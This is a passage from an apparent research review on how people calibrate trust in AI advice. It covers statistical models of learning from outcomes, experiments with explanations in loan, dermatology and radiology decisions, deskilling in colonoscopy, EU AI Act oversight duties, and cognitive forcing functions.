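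If the user assumes that the system's reliability is constant, the order of the outcomes does not affect the final estimate. Twelve correct recommendations followed by three wrong ones lead to the same estimate as those outcomes in reverse order. If reliability might be changing, recent cases should count for more.

Even a user who follows the model perfectly needs many cases. A system with 90% accuracy gets 13.5 of 15 cases right on average, and one with 80% accuracy gets 12. Chance easily hides this difference. The weaker system gets at least 14 right about one time in six, and the stronger one gets 12 or fewer right nearly one time in five. Suppose the officer wants to test whether a system is better than 80%, using the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 90%. The number of cases needed is

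*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 108

This effort gives the officer only an average across all cases. To learn where the system goes wrong, the officer has to keep a separate tally for each kind of case. If a fifth of the applications are for business loans, the officer will see 108 of them only after about 540 applications, compared with about 30 decisions in a typical experiment.

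### First impressions and reactions to errors

Several studies suggest that early mistakes damage trust more than the model predicts. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, cite *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that early errors can harm trust even if the system later becomes more accurate. A project summary from Indiana University, *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, reports the same pattern and adds that users generally forgive mistakes made late in a session. Kahr's thesis concludes that initial experiences can anchor people's behaviour and lead to temporary overreliance or underreliance.

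The evidence is not unanimous. A conference abstract published by the Berlin University Alliance reports that people rated an AI as more trustworthy when its error came early than when it came late, but the timing did not significantly affect how far they followed its advice. The researchers suspected that many participants had not noticed the errors. A late error is also fresher in people's minds when they fill in a questionnaire at the end, and people who think the system may be getting worse have good reason to give that error more weight.

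The model predicts strong reactions to errors, so they are hard to call irrational. Different reactions to the same errors would be better evidence of a departure from the model. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, report that managers made larger adjustments after poor forecasts from AI than after equally poor forecasts from traditional models. This could still fit the model if managers expected more of AI or had less experience with it, because either would make a mistake count for more.

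People also seem to give too much weight to what they have seen for themselves. Pareek and colleagues cite research by Yin and colleagues in which the accuracy people observed affected their trust regardless of the accuracy the researchers had stated. Suppose a bank has tested its system on 1,000 past loans and found 900 correct recommendations. If a loan officer then sees 10 correct recommendations in 15, the officer's estimate of the system's accuracy should fall only from 90% to 89.7%. An officer who ignored the test would put it at 67%. But an officer may reasonably doubt that the past loans resemble the current applications, and personal experience then deserves more weight.

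### Judging a system without seeing outcomes

The model assumes that users learn whether each recommendation was correct. Users who do not learn this can still compare the advice with what they already know. Pareek and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether people judge an AI this way on cases they cannot assess.

The 300 participants looked at pictures that an AI had labelled and said whether they thought each label was accurate. Half saw animals and half saw shapes. Some pictures were familiar, such as a cat or a rectangle, and others were unfamiliar, such as a markhor or a shape that the researchers had invented and named a "tenectus". Nobody was told the right answers. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten.

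Participants correctly judged whether the AI was right 99.7% of the time for familiar shapes and 90.4% for familiar animals, but only about half the time for unfamiliar pictures. They still adjusted their trust on unfamiliar pictures, where the odds that they would accept the AI's identification were about 1.6 times as high if it had just identified a familiar picture correctly. Many participants said they had deliberately used the familiar pictures as a guide.

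Some of this effect may be a response to the AI's general performance rather than its latest answer. In the middle trials, the AI was usually wrong about familiar pictures, so people who had lost confidence in it by then would produce the same pattern. Either way, participants changed how much they trusted the AI but did not learn to tell its correct answers about unfamiliar pictures from its wrong ones.

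People can use familiar cases to judge how well an AI handles unfamiliar ones only if its accuracy is similar on both. An AI may identify common animals well and rare ones poorly because its training data contained many more pictures of the common ones. Similarly, a loan officer who checks the system on straightforward applications could be misled about its accuracy on difficult ones.

Agreement is an even weaker guide when users' own answers are often wrong. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p* and the officer with probability *q*, there are two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

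agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

An officer who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate system on 66% of cases and with an 80% accurate one on 62%. The ten-point difference in accuracy becomes a four-point difference in agreement. By the same test as before, the officer would need more than 1,100 cases to tell the systems apart. An officer who treated every disagreement as the system's mistake would underestimate both systems. A system that tended to make the same mistakes as the officer would look better than it was.

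*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* describes a related experiment on detecting deepfakes. The researchers used a computational model to trace how trust changed during the task. AI advice improved people's performance, and it made no difference whether the advice appeared immediately or after they had made an initial judgement.

### Fifteen predictions about skin cancer

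In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better introduction or more experience would bring people's trust into line with an AI's performance. Their 418 participants, a representative sample of the UK population, assessed an AI's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. For each image, they saw a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a reliability score and a saliency map. The reliability score was low when the image was unlike those the AI had learned from.

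Participants received one of five introductions before they began. The last column shows the average trust each group later reported in the predictions, estimated with a statistical model that accounts for differences between the sets of images.

| Introduction | What participants saw | Average trust (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Low information | No example predictions | 67 |
| Positive examples | Two predictions about which the AI was confident | 70 |
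| Negative examples | Two predictions about which it was not confident | 71 |
| Full disclosure | One prediction of each kind | 71 |
| Limitations | One of each kind, and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's output | 73 |

After each prediction, participants used sliders to rate their trust in it and its trustworthiness, and to estimate its accuracy. The 10% of participants with the best accuracy estimates won a £1.50 bonus. Participants also completed a 30-item questionnaire about the whole system before and after the task. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between these judgements and six benchmarks of the AI's performance, including its accuracy on the images the participant had seen.

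Only disclosing the limitations reliably affected calibration, and only in the ratings of individual predictions. The group that learned about the limitations differed significantly from the low-information group in trust on three of the six benchmarks and in estimated accuracy on four. Whether the examples were positive or negative made no difference.

People who learned about the AI's weaknesses trusted it more, perhaps because they took the disclosure as a sign of honesty or simply understood the system better. This makes the effect on calibration harder to interpret. If trust is below a benchmark, anything that raises it will bring it closer, just as a merely persuasive explanation can raise accuracy. A smaller gap between trust and the benchmark therefore does not show that people could tell which predictions were wrong.

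Ventura and colleagues expected calibration to improve over the 15 predictions but found no evidence that it did. They could not test this change directly because their statistical models of calibration did not produce reliable estimates. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per prediction, but the decline was no longer significant once they accounted for the introductions.

Participants had little to learn from because they never found out which predictions were correct. They could notice that a score was low or that the saliency map highlighted the wrong area, but not whether the model was wrong more often in those cases. Even with feedback, 15 cases would have been too few to distinguish 80% accuracy from 90%. The result therefore shows that people do not become calibrated just by looking at more predictions and explanations, but it provides little evidence about what they could learn from outcomes.

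Ventura and colleagues also conclude that the images people saw mattered more than the introduction. The AI performed differently on the five sets of images, and the set people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust in individual predictions was calibrated. Much of this could be because calibration was measured as the distance between people's trust ratings and the AI's accuracy. If everyone rated every prediction 70, that distance would be 0 for a set on which the AI was 70% accurate and 20 for a set on which it was 50% accurate. The set would then explain all of the variation in calibration, even if nobody had noticed a difference between the sets. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, which is better evidence of how far people responded to what they saw.

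The experiment also raises doubts about the measures. Ratings of trust and trustworthiness correlated at .93, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and both correlated at about .9 with estimated accuracy. Researchers distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, but participants apparently did not. The questionnaire was less sensitive than the sliders. The set of images explained only 0.2% of the variation in questionnaire scores, and the best predictor was how readily people trusted AI in general before the task began. Researchers who use only a questionnaire may therefore learn more about users' existing attitudes to AI than about the system.

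### Recovery after errors

In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, trust fell when the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20%. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust went from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. When accuracy returned to 80%, trust recovered only partly among people who received no message about the change.

The learning model predicts that trust will recover only partially. After ten trials at 80% accuracy, ten at 20% and ten more at 80%, the AI has been right 18 times out of 30, or 60%. Someone who remembers the whole record should trust it less than they did after the first ten trials, even though its current accuracy is the same.

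Other participants read a message from the AI before its accuracy improved. In each message, the AI acknowledged that their trust had fallen and then apologized, denied responsibility, promised to do better, or announced that its underlying model had been updated. The announcement worked best, leaving trust about 0.7 points higher than no message did and higher than it had been at the start. The apology was the next most effective, and the denial was the least. The AI's accuracy was the same in every group.

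The announcement of an update gives users a reason to disregard the old record. But a user who disregarded it completely would have only the latest ten trials to judge by, and accuracy in those was 80%, the same as in the first ten. Trust above the initial level therefore suggests that people assumed an update must be an improvement. Any company could announce an update, whether or not the new model was better.

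Recovering trust is more complicated when a person and an AI work together and one corrects the other. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. In some conditions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course, then corrected the mistake alone, found it by asking an AI to check, or received an automatic alert from the AI. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

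The mistake lowered people's trust in the adviser and made them less willing to use the same adviser again. The AI helped correct the mistake, but this did not raise trust in the AI. Having the AI present also did not significantly reduce the damage to the adviser's reputation, although the drop in trust was smallest when the AI checked automatically.

Kim and colleagues conclude that people continue to hold the human expert responsible. A simpler explanation is that one success is too little evidence to earn the AI much credit. In the learning model, a user whose expectation of 80% reliability carries the weight of ten past cases should raise it only to about 82% after one successful correction. With roughly 26 people in each of the six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a change of that size. It also covered only one interaction, so it cannot show whether an AI that catches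 mistakes every week would gradually gain more trust.

### Updates to the model or its explanations

Developers regularly replace AI models, and each replacement makes a user's experience with the old one less relevant. Suppose a loan officer has seen 200 recommendations, 160 of which were correct. An update then lowers the system's accuracy to 60%, and 30 of the next 50 recommendations are correct. If the officer weights all the evidence equally, they estimate the system's accuracy at 190 ÷ 250 = 76%, which is far too high. If they count the old record as only ten cases, eight of them correct, the estimate is 38 ÷ 60 = 63%. Long experience slows adjustment unless users know that something has changed and discount what they learned before.

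An update can cause harm even if it makes the system more accurate. The officer in the earlier feedback example had learned that the system was usually wrong when it cited a short credit history, and got 84 of 100 applications right by rejecting those recommendations. Suppose a new version cites the same two reasons equally often but makes different mistakes.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
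| Correct when it cites existing debts | 72 of 80 | 66 of 80 |
| Correct when it cites a short credit history | 8 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| System alone | 80 | 85 |
| Officer who rejects advice based on credit history | 84 | 67 |

The system has improved by five points, but the officer now does 17 points worse. The officer needs to know that the pattern of the system's mistakes has changed, so just telling them that the new version is more accurate would not help.

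A change to the explanations alone can have a similar effect. If the bank replaces the chart of inputs with a paragraph by a language model, the advice stays the same, but the sign the officer had learned to look for may disappear. Pareek and colleagues cite research on simulated updates in which the trust of people who knew the subject fluctuated as the model and its outputs changed. Such fluctuation is appropriate if it follows real changes in quality, but a measure of average trust cannot show whether it does.

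### Systems that track trust during use

If a system could estimate a user's trust during use, it could respond when that trust was too high or too low. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that attempts this and tried it in hiring, financial and legal scenarios. CRiDiT calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The machine score, *M*, estimates how trustworthy the system is, and the human score, *H*, estimates how much the user trusts it. The gap between them determines what happens next:

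gap = *H* − *M*

If the gap exceeds a threshold, CRiDiT classifies the user as trusting the system too much. It then displays a warning and gives the language model a prompt meant to correct the imbalance. For example, if *H* is 0.85, *M* is 0.70 and the threshold is 0.10, the gap of 0.15 would trigger the warning and prompt. If the gap falls below the negative of the threshold, CRiDiT classifies the user as trusting the system too little.

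The human score is weighted about 85% on whether the user accepts the system's answers and the rest on the user's own ratings. The machine score starts from a general benchmark and changes when an observer records that something has made the system more or less trustworthy. It therefore reflects the observer's judgement and does not directly measure how good the answers are.

Ding and colleagues recorded 144 steps in 15 sessions and found that CRiDiT failed to meet its own requirements in three ways. The general benchmark was a poor starting point because it provided little information about the task. Thresholds intended to make the system respond faster in riskier situations did not do so. And when users trusted the system too much, its rules called for an explanation, although overtrust decreased in all six observed cases where a correction was given instead. Six cases are too few for a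 general conclusion, but the last result fits the experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept advice.

A more basic limitation of comparing two scores is that it doesn't show whether users accept the right advice. A user who accepts 80% of the advice from an 80% accurate system would have a gap of about zero, even if they chose which advice to accept at random. Ding and colleagues propose that future versions compare the evidence behind the scores instead. To help users reject wrong advice, that evidence would have to concern individual answers.

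Srinivasan (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, reports more encouraging results from adapting explanations to the user's current trust. The assistant gave reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. In tests with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Even poorly calibrated trust can be a useful signal here, because users with very high trust tend to accept wrong advice and those with very low trust tend to reject correct advice.

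### Studies over weeks, months and years

Most of this evidence comes from single sessions. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure accuracy, reliance and calibration immediately after people use a system. Benk and colleagues cite two earlier reviews, from 2020 and 2021, that called for research on long-term use.

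Kahr's thesis includes one of the few experiments in which participants returned after the first session. They planned deliveries with AI advice in four sessions over two weeks, while the AI's performance changed. Kahr concludes from all the studies in the thesis that people do not always adapt well to such changes. As they became more familiar with a system, they grew more tolerant of its errors. This allowed trust to recover, but Kahr warns that recovery is not always appropriate. If the system is still making the same mistakes, greater tolerance means more overreliance.

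Two related papers studied repeated legal decisions. Kahr and colleagues' *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023) varied the AI's accuracy and whether its explanations resembled human ones, while *The Trust Recovery Journey* (2024) examined the timing of errors. These studies come closer to addressing how explanations affect trust over time, but a series of decisions in one experiment is very different from months of work.

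To study longer periods of use, researchers have mainly had to rely on what users say. Kahr and colleagues' *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) draws on interviews with logistics experts who had used an AI planning system for several years and had come to trust it although they knew it was imperfect. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, their accounts suggest that long-term trust also depends on transparency, consistency and personal values. Interviews can reveal reasons that an experimenter would not think to test, but they cannot show whether the experts overruled the right plans. People who gave up on the system early are also less likely to be available for interview.

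In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Participants also worked on four mathematical problems, with or without ChatGPT. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, participants' confidence that their solutions were correct exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. They were less confident that they could prove their solutions correct, so they had some sense that they found them hard to check.

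These figures fit the idea that people get used to relying on AI without getting better at checking it, but they are not enough to establish that idea. Only 21, 36 and 23 people answered the three surveys, and some left or joined between them, so a rise in daily use could partly reflect a change in who answered. There was no comparison group without AI, and none that used AI with a different kind of explanation.

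It is not yet known whether explanations help people learn, over weeks of use, which advice is wrong, or whether people settle on a general level of trust. A study could answer this by following the same users for weeks, with and without explanations, and recording which advice was wrong. It would also need to test them without AI, since their ability to spot mistakes may decline along with the skills the system replaces.

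## Trained professionals and high-stakes decisions

Most participants in the experiments described so far were laypeople, including those in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Professionals have more to lose from a mistake and more knowledge to help them find it. If explanations fail because users have nothing to check them against, they should work better for a doctor reading a scan than for a crowd worker identifying birds. Most of the evidence on professionals comes from medicine, where researchers can recruit trained people and often confirm the right diagnosis, for example by biopsy.

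### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants real case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The clinicians worked in 13 American states, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on a US government patient-safety website. For some patients, they also saw an AI model's ratings. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians saw these ratings with a heat map of the chest X-ray.

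The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One rated pneumonia as very likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Heat maps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports the results as changes from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of about 73%.

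| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, ratings only | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model, ratings and heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points, a loss that heat maps did not repair |

Any of these clinicians could have said that bone density has no bearing on pneumonia, so the heat map contained the warning they needed. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heat map means as well as what it shows. A coloured patch over a bone marks a location but doesn't explain why it matters to the model. A busy doctor may take it for an imprecise pointer to the lung rather than evidence that the model has estimated the patient's age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could limit the harm from biased models, although nobody had established that they do.

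### Dermatologists and an AI that names its reasons

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tried to remove this ambiguity. Their system searches an image for features dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The explanation names the features and outlines them on the image. In three successive phases, 116 clinicians diagnosed melanomas and harmless moles, first without the AI, then with its diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. Balanced accuracy is the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles.

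| | Alone | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by about 18%. Accuracy and agreement with wrong diagnoses also rose, but neither change was statistically significant. The change in agreement with wrong diagnoses could plausibly be anywhere from a one-point fall to an eleven-point rise.

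These figures allow a rough estimate of *d′*, a measure of how well clinicians distinguished the AI's correct diagnoses from its wrong ones. If the AI was right on 81% of the images, as it was on its test set, clinicians accepted about 80% of its correct diagnoses without explanations and 82% with them. On that assumption, *d′* was about 0.52 without explanations and 0.46 with them, which is no real difference. Explanations left clinicians slightly more willing to accept the AI's diagnoses but no better at telling which were wrong.

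In the explanation phase, clinicians also saw how certain the AI was, but their average trust was almost the same for confident predictions (6.95) and uncertain ones (6.96). Trust varied far more with whether the AI agreed with them, averaging 7.55 when it did and 4.80 when it did not across both phases with AI.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result from a follow-up study. The researchers used a more accurate system, displayed only the explanation it was most confident about, and no longer asked for ratings of trust and confidence. The 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when they also saw the explanation, a significant difference. With the explanation, 34 dermatologists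 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Some of this gain may come from dermatologists getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. In the cases with eye-tracking data, agreement with the AI rose from 85.5% to 87.4%. Accepting more advice indiscriminately can raise accuracy by at most as many percentage points as it raises agreement, and here accuracy rose by more. The comparison is loose because the agreement figures leave out many of the cases. A second look could also have produced the improvement, since every dermatologist saw the same images first without explanations and later with them. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen. That would rule out recognition of the images as the cause, but the dermatologists could still have improved through practice at the task.

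*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment with the same fixed order, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. According to the review, their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map added. Only the improvement from adding the prediction was significant. As with laypeople, most of the benefit came from the AI's advice.

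### Chest X-rays and written reasoning

Different explanations of the same advice can lead doctors to different diagnoses. In 2022, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right six times and wrong twice. Some saw boxes around the suspicious areas, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison.

| Physicians' accuracy | Boxes | Typical X-ray |
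|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes clearly did better than those who saw the other kind of explanation. When it was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses in both groups were wrong, and the small difference between the groups could be due to chance, particularly with so few wrong cases. Physicians who saw boxes also accepted the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong, so the boxes may have helped by making them more willing to accept it. Every physician saw one kind of explanation or the other, so it is unclear whether either was better than none.

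*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a description and at least one scan, answering in free text. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats.

| | Diagnosis with little or no reasoning | List of five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
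|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first answer was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the group without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Correct diagnoses followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |

The ranges reflect whether the text accompanying the diagnosis was correct. Only step-by-step reasoning produced a significant gain, and it was also 7.2 points better than a diagnosis with little or no reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

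The table supports this conclusion only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no reasoning. They did better because they followed more of the correct diagnoses, and because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4's output was correct, but it had no significant effect on the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Spitzer and colleagues object that this last comparison leaves out the cases where the model's support made the most difference.

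Radiologists do not seem to have relied much on the quality of the AI's reasoning. They followed correct diagnoses 91% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 94% of the time when it contained errors. They probably checked the diagnosis against their own reading of the scan, which is a sensible use of expertise but makes the explanation less important. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

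### How expertise can help or hurt

An expert has more knowledge to check advice against, and also better reason to reject advice that conflicts with it. Suppose a loan system is right with probability *p* and the officer with probability *q*, there are two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and

probability that the system is right = *p*(1 − *q*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)]

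When an officer and an 80% accurate system disagree, the chance that the system is right is 63% if the officer is right 70% of the time and 31% if the officer is right 90% of the time. If nothing else about the case helps to settle the disagreement, only the less accurate officer should defer to the system. An officer who is right 70% of the time but believes the figure is 90% will never defer, and so will decide 70% of applications correctly instead of 80%.

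In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied 249 people who answered logic questions with AI advice. They found that people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on the AI, and that explaining the logic behind its advice did not help. The researchers also tried a tutorial that gave people the right answers and explained why their mistakes were wrong. It made people's views of their own ability more accurate. Those who had overrated themselves then relied on the AI somewhat more appropriately, but those who had underrated themselves did significantly worse. The researchers suggest that the second group came to feel superior to the AI after learning that they were better than they had thought.

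Part of the link between overconfidence and underreliance could be an artefact, because someone who scores badly through bad luck will also appear to have overestimated their performance. The tutorial is still a warning for professional training, because users need to know how good the AI is as well as how good they are themselves.

*AI Knows Best* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. After a short lesson, everyone judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, for example because it credited effort rather than talent. The AI was right on 16 of every 20 cases. The first, second and fourth rows of the table are published averages, and the others are estimates based on them.

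| | Trained tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Accepted correct verdicts | 79% | 87% |
| Accepted wrong verdicts | 66% | 76% |
| *d′* | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| *c* | −0.62 | −0.90 |

Chen and colleagues describe a paradox of expertise, in which tutors overrode correct advice and so gained less from the AI. In signal detection terms, the tutors were more reluctant than the online participants to accept advice, but equally good at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. The tutors were also no more accurate than the online participants without AI, so the experiment shows how people behave when they have reason to think of themselves as experts, but provides little evidence about people who are better at the task.

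Explanations did not close the gap. Written reasoning made both groups accept more wrong verdicts, and neither reasoning nor highlighted phrases significantly improved accuracy. Each also added about five seconds to decisions that otherwise took six or seven.

Results for more skilled people are mixed. Clinicians in the first melanoma experiment gained slightly more from explanations if they were more involved in dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a magnifying instrument. The follow-up found no such link, but it measured years of experience instead. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, qualified radiographers were more accurate than students whether the AI was right or wrong, but the difference was not significant. Berger and colleagues had more data, from five studies in which the same people judged the same cases with and without AI. People who were better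 at the task alone were also better with AI advice, and people at every skill level did better with advice than without it. Skill therefore seems to protect people from an AI's mistakes mainly by letting them reach the right answer themselves.

### Losing the skill needed to judge the AI

If professionals catch an AI's mistakes mostly through their own skill, anything that weakens that skill makes the mistakes more likely to go unnoticed. In a survey of US health-care workers described by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

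The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the results. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

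A decline in doctors' own ability to spot growths would matter even when the AI is on. Suppose the AI marks 90 of 100 growths and the doctor notices seven of the other ten, so together they miss three. If the doctor notices only five of those ten, they miss five, even though the AI is as good as before.

The study cannot establish that the AI caused the decline, because it compared two periods, and a change in the patients, the season or the centres' routines could have produced the same result. Zhou notes that it is unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to an examination without AI. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. There were too few procedures to analyse each doctor's results separately. The average number of adenomas per patient did not fall significantly, and the number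 of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

Other evidence is thin and mixed. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on research by Okumura and colleagues, calls their findings a reassuring signal. Both learning and deskilling are possible, since a marker on the screen can teach a doctor what to look for or make looking seem unnecessary. The Polish study did not test explanations, which could also have either effect. A doctor who reads why the AI suspects a growth may learn from the explanation, or may rely on the AI for the reasoning as well as the detection.

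### The legal duty to oversee

The law often relies on professionals to catch an AI's mistakes. Berger and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The article specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The system must enable overseers to stay aware of this tendency, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it.

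Under the Act's original timetable, this duty would apply from August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Anyone relying on Article 14 needs to check which date applies to the system.

Awareness of automation bias is a limited goal, because a loan officer who hears that people trust machines too much may become more sceptical of every recommendation, right or wrong. The difficulty of telling right recommendations from wrong ones is an argument for combining independent human and AI judgements instead of asking a person to assess the AI's advice.

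The experiments with doctors also made mistakes easier to anticipate than they are in routine work. Half of the lesions in the second melanoma study were cancerous and a quarter of the chest X-ray advice was wrong, while in a clinic most moles are harmless and a good system may go days without an error. Researchers do not yet know whether explanations help professionals catch an AI's mistakes when those mistakes are rare and the professionals' skills may be changing.

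## Ways to support judgement other than explaining

Adding an explanation does not change the other steps in a decision. The loan officer still sees a recommendation, judges it alone, and accepts or rejects it. Designers can instead change these steps by delaying the recommendation, leaving it out, training the officer on the system's mistakes, or adding a second adviser. They can also stop asking the officer to judge the advice. As with explanations, the question for all of these methods is whether people get better at telling correct from wrong advice (a higher *d′*) or only accept more or less of it (a different *c*).

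### Deciding first or waiting

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt a quick decision so that the user has to think. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing functions with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. For the rest, its list of ingredients left out the right one, so participants could spot the mistake by comparing the list with the picture. Some participants saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button, depending on the forcing function.

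| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but hardly changed total accuracy, so people must also have rejected more correct advice. The averages imply that they accepted about 72% of correct advice when they saw it immediately and 67% with forcing. On these figures, forcing seems to have made people better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice (*d′* rises from about 0.2 to 0.5) and more reluctant to accept advice overall (*c* rises from about −0.5 to −0.2).

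Part of the higher *d′* must come from people's own knowledge, since someone who answers first can keep that answer. Even so, forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. It is also unclear whether the explanations contributed anything, because every group with a forcing function also got explanations.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though neither difference was significant. The people who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong.

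Forcing functions do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports a more favourable result with people who marked brief disturbances in sleep recordings. Using the AI to check their finished work, instead of having it from the start, reduced systematic under-counting by about 24 percentage points. The AI's transparency also mattered most at this stage, so explanations may be more useful to someone who has already formed a view. Many participants still preferred to have the AI from the start.

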